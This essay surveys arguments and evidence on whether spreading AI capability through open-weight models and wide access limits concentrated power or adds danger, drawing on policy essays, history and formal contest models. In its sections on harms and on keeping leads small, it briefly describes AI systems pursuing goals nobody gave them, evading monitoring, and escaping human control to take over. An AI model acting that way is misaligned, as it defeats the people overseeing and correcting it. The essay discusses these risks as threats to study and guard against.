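# Spreading AI capability as a check on power and harm: the arguments, the historical record and the evidence so far

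## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Intelligence diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) capability to many independent people and groups. The phrase has no single author or settled definition. Capability means what a person, a group or an AI system can do in practice, given its knowledge, tools and organisation. Some writers on AI safety want diffusion to happen bottom-up, through users, small groups and freely downloadable models, rather than through a government or leading company that hands out access. They reason that if very many people have capable AI, nobody can use it to dominate the rest. Their critics expect the better-equipped to win anyway, as they often have in the past, while more people gain the means to do serious harm.

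The advocates fear concentration of power, a state in which a few actors can impose decisions that others cannot resist or reverse. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone plotting it. AI systems grow bigger and more expensive, the few parties who can afford them capture the value they generate, and the prospect of economic or military advantage tempts people to give the systems more control. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) argues that restricting access in the name of safety leaves a handful of private companies to decide who may work on the most advanced systems.

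*Resilience via fragmented power* states a very strong version of the hypothesis, that a world of fragmented power "cannot be dominated or destroyed by a small group". The claims about domination and destruction need different support. If power is fragmented, then almost by definition no group has enough of it to dominate. But the same essay traces existential risk to enormous destructive power in the hands of individuals or small groups, and giving everyone capable AI could give more of them that power. Whether this happens depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both sides have it.

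The strongest form of the historical objection is that winning depends on relative capability. Groups with better knowledge, tools and organisation have often subdued larger ones (the Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual example). Giving everyone a capable model makes them all more capable, but it may leave the gap between them unchanged. It may even widen the gap, because people who already have money, hardware and staff can get more out of the same model. How much a gap matters depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly an advantage in capability raises the chance of winning a contest. In formal models, decisiveness is an exponent, *m*. When *m* = 0, the stronger side has no better odds than the weaker, and as *m* grows, even a small advantage comes close to guaranteeing a win.

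### Open models, closed models and the lag between them

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, is available only through its owner's service, and the owner can screen requests, set the price or cut a user off.

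The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, lists seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can access to models released with their training code and data. Most models that people call "open source" fall short of the last level because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who stored a copy can post it again. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove the refusals its developer built in. For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share.

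The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. The lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming available to a wider group. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Such comparisons leave out systems that developers keep for their own use.

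A lag in months is also a poor guide to relative power unless the pace of progress is known. If capability, on some measure, doubles every *d* months, a group *L* months behind faces a rival 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a six-month lag, the rival is about 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes a year, and 4 times as capable if it takes three months. If progress speeds up, the capability gap can therefore grow even as the lag shrinks.

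Access to a model also gives its holder little power without complementary resources such as money, data, skills, organisation and compute, which is the hardware and time needed to train and run AI models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems themselves. A model that can only describe an operation becomes more consequential when an outside service lets it carry the operation out, even though its weights have not changed.

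### Four things that can spread

The phrase "AI in many hands" doesn't specify what is being spread. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, found that companies use "democratisation" for four different aims: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider share of its profits, and a wider say in its governance. For a question about power, it helps to split development into altering an existing model and training a new one, because altering costs far less. Profits can be grouped with the complementary resources. That leaves four things whose spread has different consequences.

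| What spreads | What the holder can do | Who can still take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | Give it tasks through an app or a paid connection | The company that runs the service |
| Ability to modify a model | Retrain it for new purposes, or strip out its safeguards | Nobody can recall downloaded weights; a company can withdraw retraining that it offers as a service |
| Ability to build a model | Train a new one from scratch | Suppliers of chips, data and money |
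| Control over decisions | Help settle what developers may build, release and sell | Whoever has authority over the decision process |

Building is the hardest of the four to spread. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Loose coalitions have built models on a smaller scale. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages and that more than a thousand volunteers developed over a year. A company coordinated the volunteers and the French government provided funding, so even this case is not purely bottom-up.

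The ability to modify models sometimes spreads against the developer's wishes. Meta gave the weights of its early LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked within a week and anyone could download them. Google researchers withheld the code for an image-generation technique because it could be used to deceive people, but one person reproduced it in eleven days.

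The four can also conflict. If the public wants to restrict a dangerous system, spreading control over decisions means limiting its use and modification. Seger and colleagues give the collective decision precedence because they see wide access as valuable only insofar as it serves the interests of the people it affects. A supporter of bottom-up diffusion can reply that a restriction needs an enforcer, and that an enforcer strong enough to keep AI from everyone else is itself a concentration of power. Both sides can call their position "democratic", so the word doesn't settle the disagreement.

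### Concentrated and distributed takeoff

The same ambiguity affects forecasts. AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and they long argued over whether it would be fast or slow. Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes on AI and power, proposed a different scale, which runs from a concentrated takeoff inside one organisation in one country to a distributed takeoff across many organisations and countries.

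Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that the scale matters but objected that "concentrated" can mean three different things. Development is concentrated when a few organisations produce most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated when a few companies run the machines that everyone uses to access those models. Control is concentrated when a few people, or one AI system, determine which tasks the models perform. Barnett interpreted the evidence in 2024 as showing that development was concentrating and services were consolidating, but that control remained widely spread because a great many users decided what to ask for.

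A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* answered that these kinds of concentration form a chain of dependence. The commenter argued that whoever dominates development or services can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and expected them to do so. Barnett replied that Amazon owns the servers it rents out but lets customers run what they like because it depends on their payments, and that contracts and law could protect AI users as they protect a bank's depositors.

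The reply holds only as long as the provider needs the customers. In a takeoff, a company might earn more by using its machines for its own projects than by renting them out, which would weaken the commercial restraint when it matters most. Barnett conceded that apparent control can be illusory, for instance if a government nationalises the industry, but called that a mistake about who held control rather than a fault in the categories. That is a fair defence of the categories, but it also means that the number of users is weak evidence of who would prevail in a conflict. Open weights take away the provider's power to switch off the service, but users can still be controlled through the supply of hardware.

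### Three harms

Debates about AI safety often fail to separate three harms, which are misuse by small actors, misuse by large actors and the risks from autonomous AI. Spreading AI can increase some of these harms and reduce others. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, makes much the same distinction.

Misuse by individuals is deliberate harm done with AI by a person or small group with no state or large company behind them. It may happen even when the AI works exactly as intended. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery. Mainly pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from these tools, but anyone who has one can use it to find new toxins, so universal access would add a good deal of danger for little benefit.

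It is less clear how many people could exploit a frontier model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which confines the risk of misuse mostly to well-resourced actors. This is reassuring about misuse but complicates the case for diffusion, because the same requirements make it harder for ordinary people to gain the power that open weights are supposed to give them.

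Domination by a few people is the harm that diffusion is meant to prevent. Imagine a country whose businesses and newspapers all depend on one company's closed model. The company could raise the price for a rival or cut off a critic. These threats would be much weaker if customers could run a downloaded model of similar quality. Tse and colleagues list the "diffusion of power" among the benefits of open weights. Amodei also fears domination, in the form of AI-enabled totalitarianism, but Amodei's remedies include strict export controls on critical hardware. People who share this fear can want opposite policies, depending on who they expect to dominate.

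The third harm is loss of control to AI systems, in which the systems act on goals nobody gave them and people can no longer stop or correct them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version that involves no revolt, in which institutions delegate so much that they lose the practical ability to take decisions back.

The effect of diffusion on this harm is disputed. Barnett argues that if many users direct AI systems towards different ends, the systems are less likely to combine into one agent stronger than the rest of the world. That argument holds only if the systems are independent of one another, and a million users may all be running copies of one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, possibly including an ability to evade monitoring, and that the original developer cannot make them install a correction.

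Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models itself. A larger problem is that, according to the framework, developers cannot see what happens to a model after they release it, so evidence would be scarce even if open release did make loss of control worse.

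### What an "intelligence advantage" is

To compare AI with historical cases, we need a measure that applies to both a sixteenth-century army and a company with a data centre. In this report, an intelligence advantage between human groups means a lead in accumulated knowledge, tools and organisation. The historical cases involve differences in these three things and give no evidence of inborn differences between peoples. A child taken from one side and raised on the other would have grown up with the second side's writing, weapons and institutions.

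AI fits this definition in one respect. According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, large models let people draw on information that others have accumulated, as writing and print do, and reorganise it, as markets and state bureaucracies do. That makes the printing press a reasonable comparison. AI fits the definition less well when software gives a model tools and memory and lets it keep working without supervision. Muskets and books cannot plan their own next step, so the historical record is relevant to domination and misuse but provides almost no evidence about loss of control.

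### What each kind of evidence can show

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, in arguments about catastrophe, support for one step in a chain of events is not support for the whole chain. The same rule applies here. Different evidence bears on each of the steps by which a lead in AI could end in domination: a group must gain the lead, keep it, turn it into force or leverage, and overcome everyone who resists.

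Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. Researchers can use them to expose a contradiction in an argument or to find the point at which a small lead becomes overwhelming, but researchers cannot tell from a model alone which side of that point the world is on.

Archaeology covers periods that no other source does, and it can establish which tools a population had when another population replaced it. But it rarely reveals motives, and most perishable tools don't survive. Case histories supply the motives and the sequence of events, so they can prove that a mechanism operated at least once. They are poor guides to how often it operates, because successful conquests leave fuller records than expeditions whose members starved on the way.

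Statistical studies address how often something happens by comparing many places, such as towns with and without a printing press. Towns that adopted the press early usually already differed from the others, so it is hard to separate the effect of the press from the effect of those differences. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning access to AI at random, but they run for only hours or weeks, for small stakes, with whatever models were current at the time.

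Observing AI in use provides the only evidence about the real technology at full scale, but this evidence is weak for rare disasters. If *n* similar and independent releases have passed without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred releases without a catastrophe, the next could therefore still have a 3% chance of causing one, and it will probably be more capable than the earlier releases.

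## Why wider access to AI might limit power and harm

The case for intelligence diffusion assumes that concentrated power is among the worst things AI could bring about, and many specialists agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI over the next five years.

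Power centralisation ranked fourth by severity, scoring 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. On average, the experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and at 11% with practical, cost-effective safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. When the experts each named the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% included.

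These percentages summarise beliefs, and the category combines domination by a few with an unfair division of AI's benefits, which is often a milder problem. The ranking also doesn't show which remedy is best. Weapons and cyberattacks, which wide access could make worse, scored about as high as power centralisation. The experts gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and governments rather than users.

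So advocates of diffusion need a further argument for why wide access would reduce domination or harm. They make four, which people often conflate. The first is that no actor would get far enough ahead to dominate. The second is that people who own AI tools would stay useful to their rulers, who would have to bargain with them. The third is that defenders would have the same tools as attackers, and the fourth is that dissidents could work without a company or state watching them or cutting them off. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so any of them could fail while the others hold.

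### Keeping any one lead small

In 2023, a group of researchers proposed safety standards and possibly licences for companies developing the most capable models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that this would create the danger it was meant to prevent. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer or a pen incapable of harm, so a regulator who wants to rule out misuse must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model, which they can study, retrain and use to build its successor. They pull further ahead with each generation, while the licensing rules keep new rivals out. Howard feared that a few groups could become more powerful than any state, and pointed out that large differences in power have historically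 led to violence and subservience.

Howard also expected models to leak despite the restrictions, because an insider can copy a model's weights. He argued that leaks would narrow the gap only for some. People willing to use bribery or blackmail could steal a model, and rich organisations could train their own for about $100 million, but the law-abiding public would be left with the restricted service. In July 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of training a new frontier model now runs into the billions. Far fewer organisations can afford to train their own at that price.

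Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, extends the principle to AI systems themselves. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", Barak writes in *All Watched Over*, not even a benevolent AI that looks after people as a parent looks after children. Barak cites the personal computer as a precedent. In the 1970s hobbyists in California set out to replace the large, expensive machines of companies such as IBM with small, cheap ones, and their movement led to the Apple II.

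Barak concedes that AI is moving away from diffusion. According to scaling laws, developers get more capable AI by using more compute, data and electricity. But he argues that this doesn't settle who holds power, because people, institutions and legislators can choose to trade some efficiency for individual autonomy. If so, they would have to keep choosing diffusion against the economic incentives, and free downloads alone would not produce it.

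In *The Intelligence Curse*, a long essay from 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect data shortages and slow progress in robotics to keep AI improving gradually, so the first group whose AI can improve itself would not automatically get a huge lead. They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that escapes human control, arguing that a takeover would be harder if everyone else had capable AI too. They accept that this reasoning fails if self-improvement is extremely fast, in which case the priority is to make sure that nobody ever creates such a system.

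The argument depends on the remaining gap being small in its effects as well as in months or test scores. Drago and Laine note in a footnote that by the time a powerful model is cheap enough for everyone, richer rivals may be able to afford a much better one. Whether that matters depends on how useful the extra intelligence is. A slight advantage can win the whole reward in financial trading or a race to make a discovery, but more intelligence may add little when success depends on finding one missing fact or predicting a chaotic system. Drago and Laine know of no general argument either way. Unequal access to compute makes the problem worse, even when everyone has the same model.

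Advocates also disagree about whose lead should be small. Microsoft (2026) and more than 150 other companies, many with a commercial stake in open models, signed a letter in favour of open weights. They argued that an open ecosystem would secure American leadership in AI and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. That would spread power within the United States while preserving the country's lead over others. Drago and Laine would make an exception for totalitarian states, restricting their access to AI. Open weights are poorly suited to preserving a national lead or restricting particular states' access, because people in any country can copy them.

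### Staying useful to the powerful

Drago and Laine worry more that the powerful will neglect ordinary people than that they will conquer them. Governments today need people for their economies and armies, and companies need skilled staff and paying customers. Ordinary people can therefore withhold something the powerful need, which gives the powerful a reason to offer them wages, education and political rights. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse institutions, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect something similar if AI replaces human labour. Power would then come from land, capital and control over AI, and rulers would lose their incentive to invest in anyone else.

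Drago and Laine want diffusion to preserve that incentive for as long as possible. At first this would mean building tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. A small business could retrain a model on its own local knowledge, keep its data out of the hands of large AI companies and run the model on hardware it controls. If an AI system could do most of a skilled job for $20,000 a year, an employer could use it to replace a worker, but few workers could afford to buy one and compete. Drago and Laine think open-weight models would help push such prices down.

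Drago and Laine expect that later, when AI can do most work better than people, people will live mainly by owning and directing AI. They imagine AI agents that each act for one person and rely on that person's judgement and taste. Each agent would earn its owner an income, which the state would tax, so the state would still depend on its citizens.

Ownership alone doesn't give people bargaining power, though. They must be able to withhold something that rulers cannot get elsewhere, and a ruler can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else. To stay useful, people must add something scarce to the model, such as private data, local knowledge or good judgement. If AI works well enough without these, a free model gives citizens no extra leverage.

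Drago and Laine admit that human augmentation is only a temporary solution, but in 2025 they thought there would be at least a few years to use it. Part of their evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. On the trend at the time, AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks 80% of the time.

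The trend has since become much steeper. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will complete tasks that take a working month, about 170 hours, at the same success rate in less than a year. Reaching an 80% success rate would take longer, but probably far less than seven years. These figures suggest that there is less time to spread ownership than the essay assumed. They don't show that people are about to become unnecessary, because Drago and Laine also expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that need a lot of context.

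Augmentation could also increase inequality among the people it helps. Drago and Laine expect more people to reach the top level in their fields, but with even larger differences in what they achieve and earn. A state might then need only a small, talented part of its population. They think it would still have a reason to invest in people, to cultivate exceptional talent. But they also expect redistribution to become more important, so the argument again depends on political institutions.

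### Giving defenders the same tools

The third case for wide access concerns harm more than domination. Most people are not criminals, so if everyone has capable AI, far more people will use it to protect than to attack. Howard argued that experts in computer security and biological weapons could then use the best models to look for threats together, instead of leaving the work to a handful of people at one company. If attackers can use AI to find vulnerable infrastructure, its owners can use it to find the same weaknesses.

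But finding a weakness is easier than fixing it. Howard gave the example of desktop DNA printers that could make a dangerous pathogen. Securing all of them would be a big job, though smaller and less intrusive than controlling every computer.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks equal access is not enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) favours "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power ahead of those that help attackers or a ruling elite. He argues that small self-governing communities can survive next to stronger neighbours if defence is easy, but that spreading technology when attack is easy leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of power becoming concentrated again because someone offers protection and then stays in charge permanently.

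Buterin illustrates the alternative with an imagined pandemic in 2042. An update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and laboratories prepare to make a vaccine from published instructions. Air filters have already cut transmission. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers warn them and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak dies away. Air filters are of little use to an attacker, but a general-purpose AI model can help either side. Whether handing out models favours defenders therefore depends on the offence–defence balance, not just on whether defenders outnumber attackers.

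Drago and Laine turn the same concern into three ordered priorities: avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratise institutions. They put averting catastrophes first partly because a disaster would give governments a reason to lock AI down, and governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency. In *The Intelligence Curse* they call for large state-backed programmes to develop protective technology. They also want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, public health agencies to check wastewater for new pathogens, and programmers to use AI to rewrite insecure old software. But nobody enforces this order of priorities, so developers can release powerful models before any of these protections exist.

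The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for building society's ability to withstand and recover from harm (resilience) over trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading (nonproliferation). They made resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defences across society. If someone steals the restricted model or independently builds an equivalent, there may be few other defences in place.

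Narayanan and Kapoor also object to extraordinary restrictions on principle. According to a summary by Downes, an education researcher, they argue that such restrictions respond to expected harms rather than harms that have happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypass the normal processes of government. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a practical objection to the move towards tighter control after Anthropic developed a model called Mythos. It warns that focusing on keeping such models from bad actors may take money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

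Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a weakness of resilience is that it requires many more organisations to act. A limit on frontier models binds a few companies, but resilience would require hospitals, water suppliers and local governments to improve their own defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in this, which they blame on a slow policy process and the fact that rules are easier to justify for AI companies than for society at large.

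The argument from defence therefore assumes that defenders will put their tools to use about as quickly as attackers. That is easier to believe if change is slow. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, but the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. In a faster transition, a hospital could have access to the same model as its attacker but not yet have installed the fixes the model suggested.

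### Working beyond the reach of a company or state

The last argument is about independence from AI companies. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI's help. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. The company may also require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, she doesn't have to go through a company.

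Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which in the past year has given AI assistants to dozens of activists from countries including Serbia, Afghanistan and Venezuela. By describing what they wanted in ordinary language, activists have created online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, safer tools for organising protests and ways to communicate when the internet is down. Small groups could rarely have paid programmers to build such things.

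The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) suggests that dissidents may gain more from AI than dictators do. Dictators already have investigators, designers and public relations firms, so AI assistants add little to their power, whereas many dissident groups have none of these. This is plausible for office work but less so for surveillance, where a state can use AI to search phone records and camera footage that it already holds and its opponents lack.

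Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, judged that authoritarian governments had gained a significant advantage, and that activists often lacked the money and training to respond. HRF's programme addresses the lack of training, but its examples show what activists have made with AI, not whether they have reduced that advantage.

The independence is also incomplete. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need, so HRF's system offers two alternatives. Activists can use a leading company's model, which can expose what they type, or a model on a rented machine inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of hardware whose contents the operator cannot read. The rented machine gives them privacy, but they still depend on its owner, who could switch it off.

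Even a strong model on a laptop protects only part of what a dissident does. The state may have put spyware on the laptop, and she still has to send her plan to other people. The argument holds only if private models are good enough, the user's devices and messages are secure, and the state doesn't gain more from AI than its opponents. Even then, a model that nobody can monitor or take away would protect someone planning an attack just as well as it protects a dissident.

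### How much openness, and who steps in

People who share these hopes disagree about how to widen access. Konwinski rejects both restricted access and "openness at all costs". *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies, governments and charities would give independent scientists the compute, models and staff they need to work at the frontier.

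Konwinski illustrates the problem with an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed it was entitled to make the decision. The case for a commons is that safety depends on finding and correcting errors, and that more people with access will find more of them. The idea is modeled on the early internet, where Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee created protocols and a web that anyone could build on without permission.

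A commons would mainly help researchers. It could weaken AI companies' control over what scientists study and improve defences for everyone, but it would do little by itself for a dissident who needs a private model or a worker who needs something to bargain with. Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest AI companies, and hopes that having less money will push researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

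Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress*, is more sceptical of decentralisation itself. Some activists want communities to own and govern small AI models in place of those from large companies. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Chalmers objects that these activists don't explain who counts as the community, how to stop an organised minority from taking over, or who would pay for the computers and settle disputes.

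Chalmers prefers an arrangement that the political economist Elinor Ostrom called "nested enterprises". In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers share out the water from each canal, and a water court in Valencia has settled disputes between them for at least five centuries. With AI, doctors' organisations, for example, would set rules for its use in medicine, and insurers would charge more to clinicians who ignored them. States would handle problems too large for any profession, such as protecting frontier models from theft.

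One reader of *When Decentralization Fails* warned that a profession might call AI unsafe to protect its members' jobs, whereas farmers who share a canal want to keep using it. Chalmers doesn't claim that the arrangement would spread control over frontier models, which a handful of companies would still build. It would make those companies answer to many institutions at once, and Chalmers thinks freedom depends more on this than on keeping power small.

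Buterin is much keener on decentralisation but also thinks a central way to slow AI down may be needed. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would apply to every chip or none, so the signatories could not favour one company or country.

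Barak doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, and anyone proposing such a brake would have to answer that objection. But open weights also limit what a framework like Chalmers's can do. A water court can change who gets water next week, but no institution can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An institution would have to act before the release, or afterwards through the chips, services and laws that the model's users still depend on.

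## Models of when a lead gives control and when wide access adds danger

Nobody can recall an AI model once it has been downloaded, so its developer has to judge before release whether it will weaken a dominant actor or arm a dangerous one. That judgement depends on quantities people rarely state, such as how much being stronger improves an actor's odds of winning, and how likely any one user is to cause a disaster. Simple mathematical models can't supply these quantities, but they show how much the judgement depends on them.

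### The contest formula

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a formula for contests in which rivals spend resources to win a prize, such as a favour from a government. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. For two sides, the formula is

*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the strengths the two sides commit, measured in soldiers, money, computing power or whatever else the contest requires. *p*₁ is side 1's chance of winning, or its share of the prize if the sides can divide it. The exponent *m* is the contest's decisiveness.

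If side 1 is twice as strong as side 2, it wins 59% of the time at *m* = 0.5, 67% at *m* = 1 and 89% at *m* = 3. A lead of only 10% gives it a 57% chance of winning at *m* = 3 and a 95% chance at *m* = 30.

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain *m* in terms of luck. They multiply each side's strength by a random factor, and the side with the higher result wins. If the random factor varies widely, *m* is low and the weaker side often wins. Decisiveness therefore depends on the contest rather than the technology. A slightly better AI model might win a trading firm most of the deals it competes for but gain a newspaper few extra readers.

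Jia and Skaperdas also allow for an advantage in attacking or defending by multiplying each side's term in the formula by a constant. A defender with half the attacker's strength has an even chance at *m* = 1 if its constant is twice the attacker's, but at *m* = 3 its constant must be eight times the attacker's. A weaker defender therefore needs a more favourable offence–defence balance when the contest is more decisive.

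The formula also makes the historical objection to diffusion more precise. Only the ratio between the two strengths matters, so an AI model that doubles everyone's strength leaves their chances of winning unchanged. If the model adds the same amount to everyone's strength, the stronger side's relative lead shrinks. For example, if two sides with strengths of 2 and 1 each gain 3, the stronger side's chance of winning falls from 67% to 56% at *m* = 1. Free access to AI will probably act more like addition when the model does a whole job by itself, and more like multiplication when the results depend on the staff, data and hardware its user already has.

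Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula best suited an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. For conflicts with places to hide, poor information or a winner who tires, he proposed a formula based on the difference in strength, *p*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*F*₂ − *F*₁))), where *k* measures decisiveness. Under this formula, adding the same amount to both sides' strength leaves the odds unchanged, but doubling both strengths helps the stronger side. With *k* = 1 and strengths of 2 and 1, doubling raises the stronger side's chance from 73% to 88%. So a technology that multiplies everyone's strength equally doesn't help the weaker side under either formula.

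Under the difference formula, a side can also keep part of the prize without fighting. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one player values the prize four times as highly as the other. That player commits about 66 units of effort and gets 93% of the prize, while the other commits none and gets 7%. Neither could do better by changing only its own effort. A leader may therefore dominate without a battle, because its rivals judge that the share they would save by resisting isn't worth the effort.

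Researchers know little about the value of *m* in real conflicts. Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate such formulas from wars. The main data set covers battles from 1600 to 1989, and the historians who rated each army's leadership and morale already knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas describe an analysis of these battles by Rotte and Schmidt, in which better leadership raised the attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, while the effect of better technology was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That may partly be because armies that fought major battles against each other often had similar weapons, so the result doesn't show that a very large technological lead wouldn't matter.

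### Whether a lead grows or fades

A rival can win one contest without dominating everyone permanently. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer asked when rivals can coexist with no authority above them. He calls this anarchy, meaning a kind of order rather than chaos. A 2009 edition of the essay gives the examples of gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners defending their claims in the California gold rush and states competing for the world's resources.

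In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, each rival divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them. He concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it gives way either to a hierarchy or to a formless scramble in which nobody holds on to resources. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), he argued that because each success makes the next more likely, one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low.

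In a simplified example, two sides divide a fixed stock of resources each year in proportion to their chances under the ratio formula, and each side's share becomes its strength the following year. One side starts out twice as strong as the other. At *m* = 0.5, its advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.41 after one year and 1.19 after two. At *m* = 1, it stays at 2. At *m* = 3, it grows to 8 and then to 512.

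Howard fears a loop of this kind, in which a company uses each model to build a better one. Whether the lead grows depends on how much a better model speeds up the next round of research. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a follower can catch up even while the leader keeps improving.

### One leader against nine rivals

Tullock's formula extends to any number of contestants. Each contestant's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power *m*, divided by the sum of every contestant's strength raised to the same power. If an actor of strength 2 faces nine rivals of strength 1 each, the rivals together are four and a half times as strong as the leader, but their advantage depends on how they fight.

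| Decisiveness | Everyone fights for themselves at once | The leader fights rivals one at a time, absorbing each loser's strength | The nine pool their strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 14% | 4% | 32% |
| *m* = 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| *m* = 3 | 47% | 83% | 1% |

*The leader's chance of defeating all nine rivals.*

When decisiveness is high (*m* = 3), the leader wins 47% of the time if the nine rivals fight separately, and each rival wins 6% of the time. If the nine pool their strength, the leader's chance drops to about 1%. If the leader can fight them one at a time and recruit the losers, its chance is 83%. Wide distribution therefore restrains a leader only if the others can combine or decisiveness is low. At *m* = 0.5, the nine do worse by combining, because the contest is random enough that nine separate chances are worth more than one strong contestant.

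A model of battles gives a similar result. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, uses equations that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in which each side destroys the other's forces at a rate proportional to its own numbers. Without reinforcements, a side's fighting strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number, so a side with half as many weapons as its opponent needs them to be four times as good to be equally strong.

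Suppose an army of 10,000 meets two equally well-armed armies of 7,000. If it fights them one after the other, it beats the first with about 7,100 soldiers left and the second with about 1,400 left. If the two armies join first, they win with about 9,800 left. These figures come from the "square law", which assumes that soldiers can all aim at the enemy, that fielding more of them doesn't help the enemy score more hits, and that luck plays no part.

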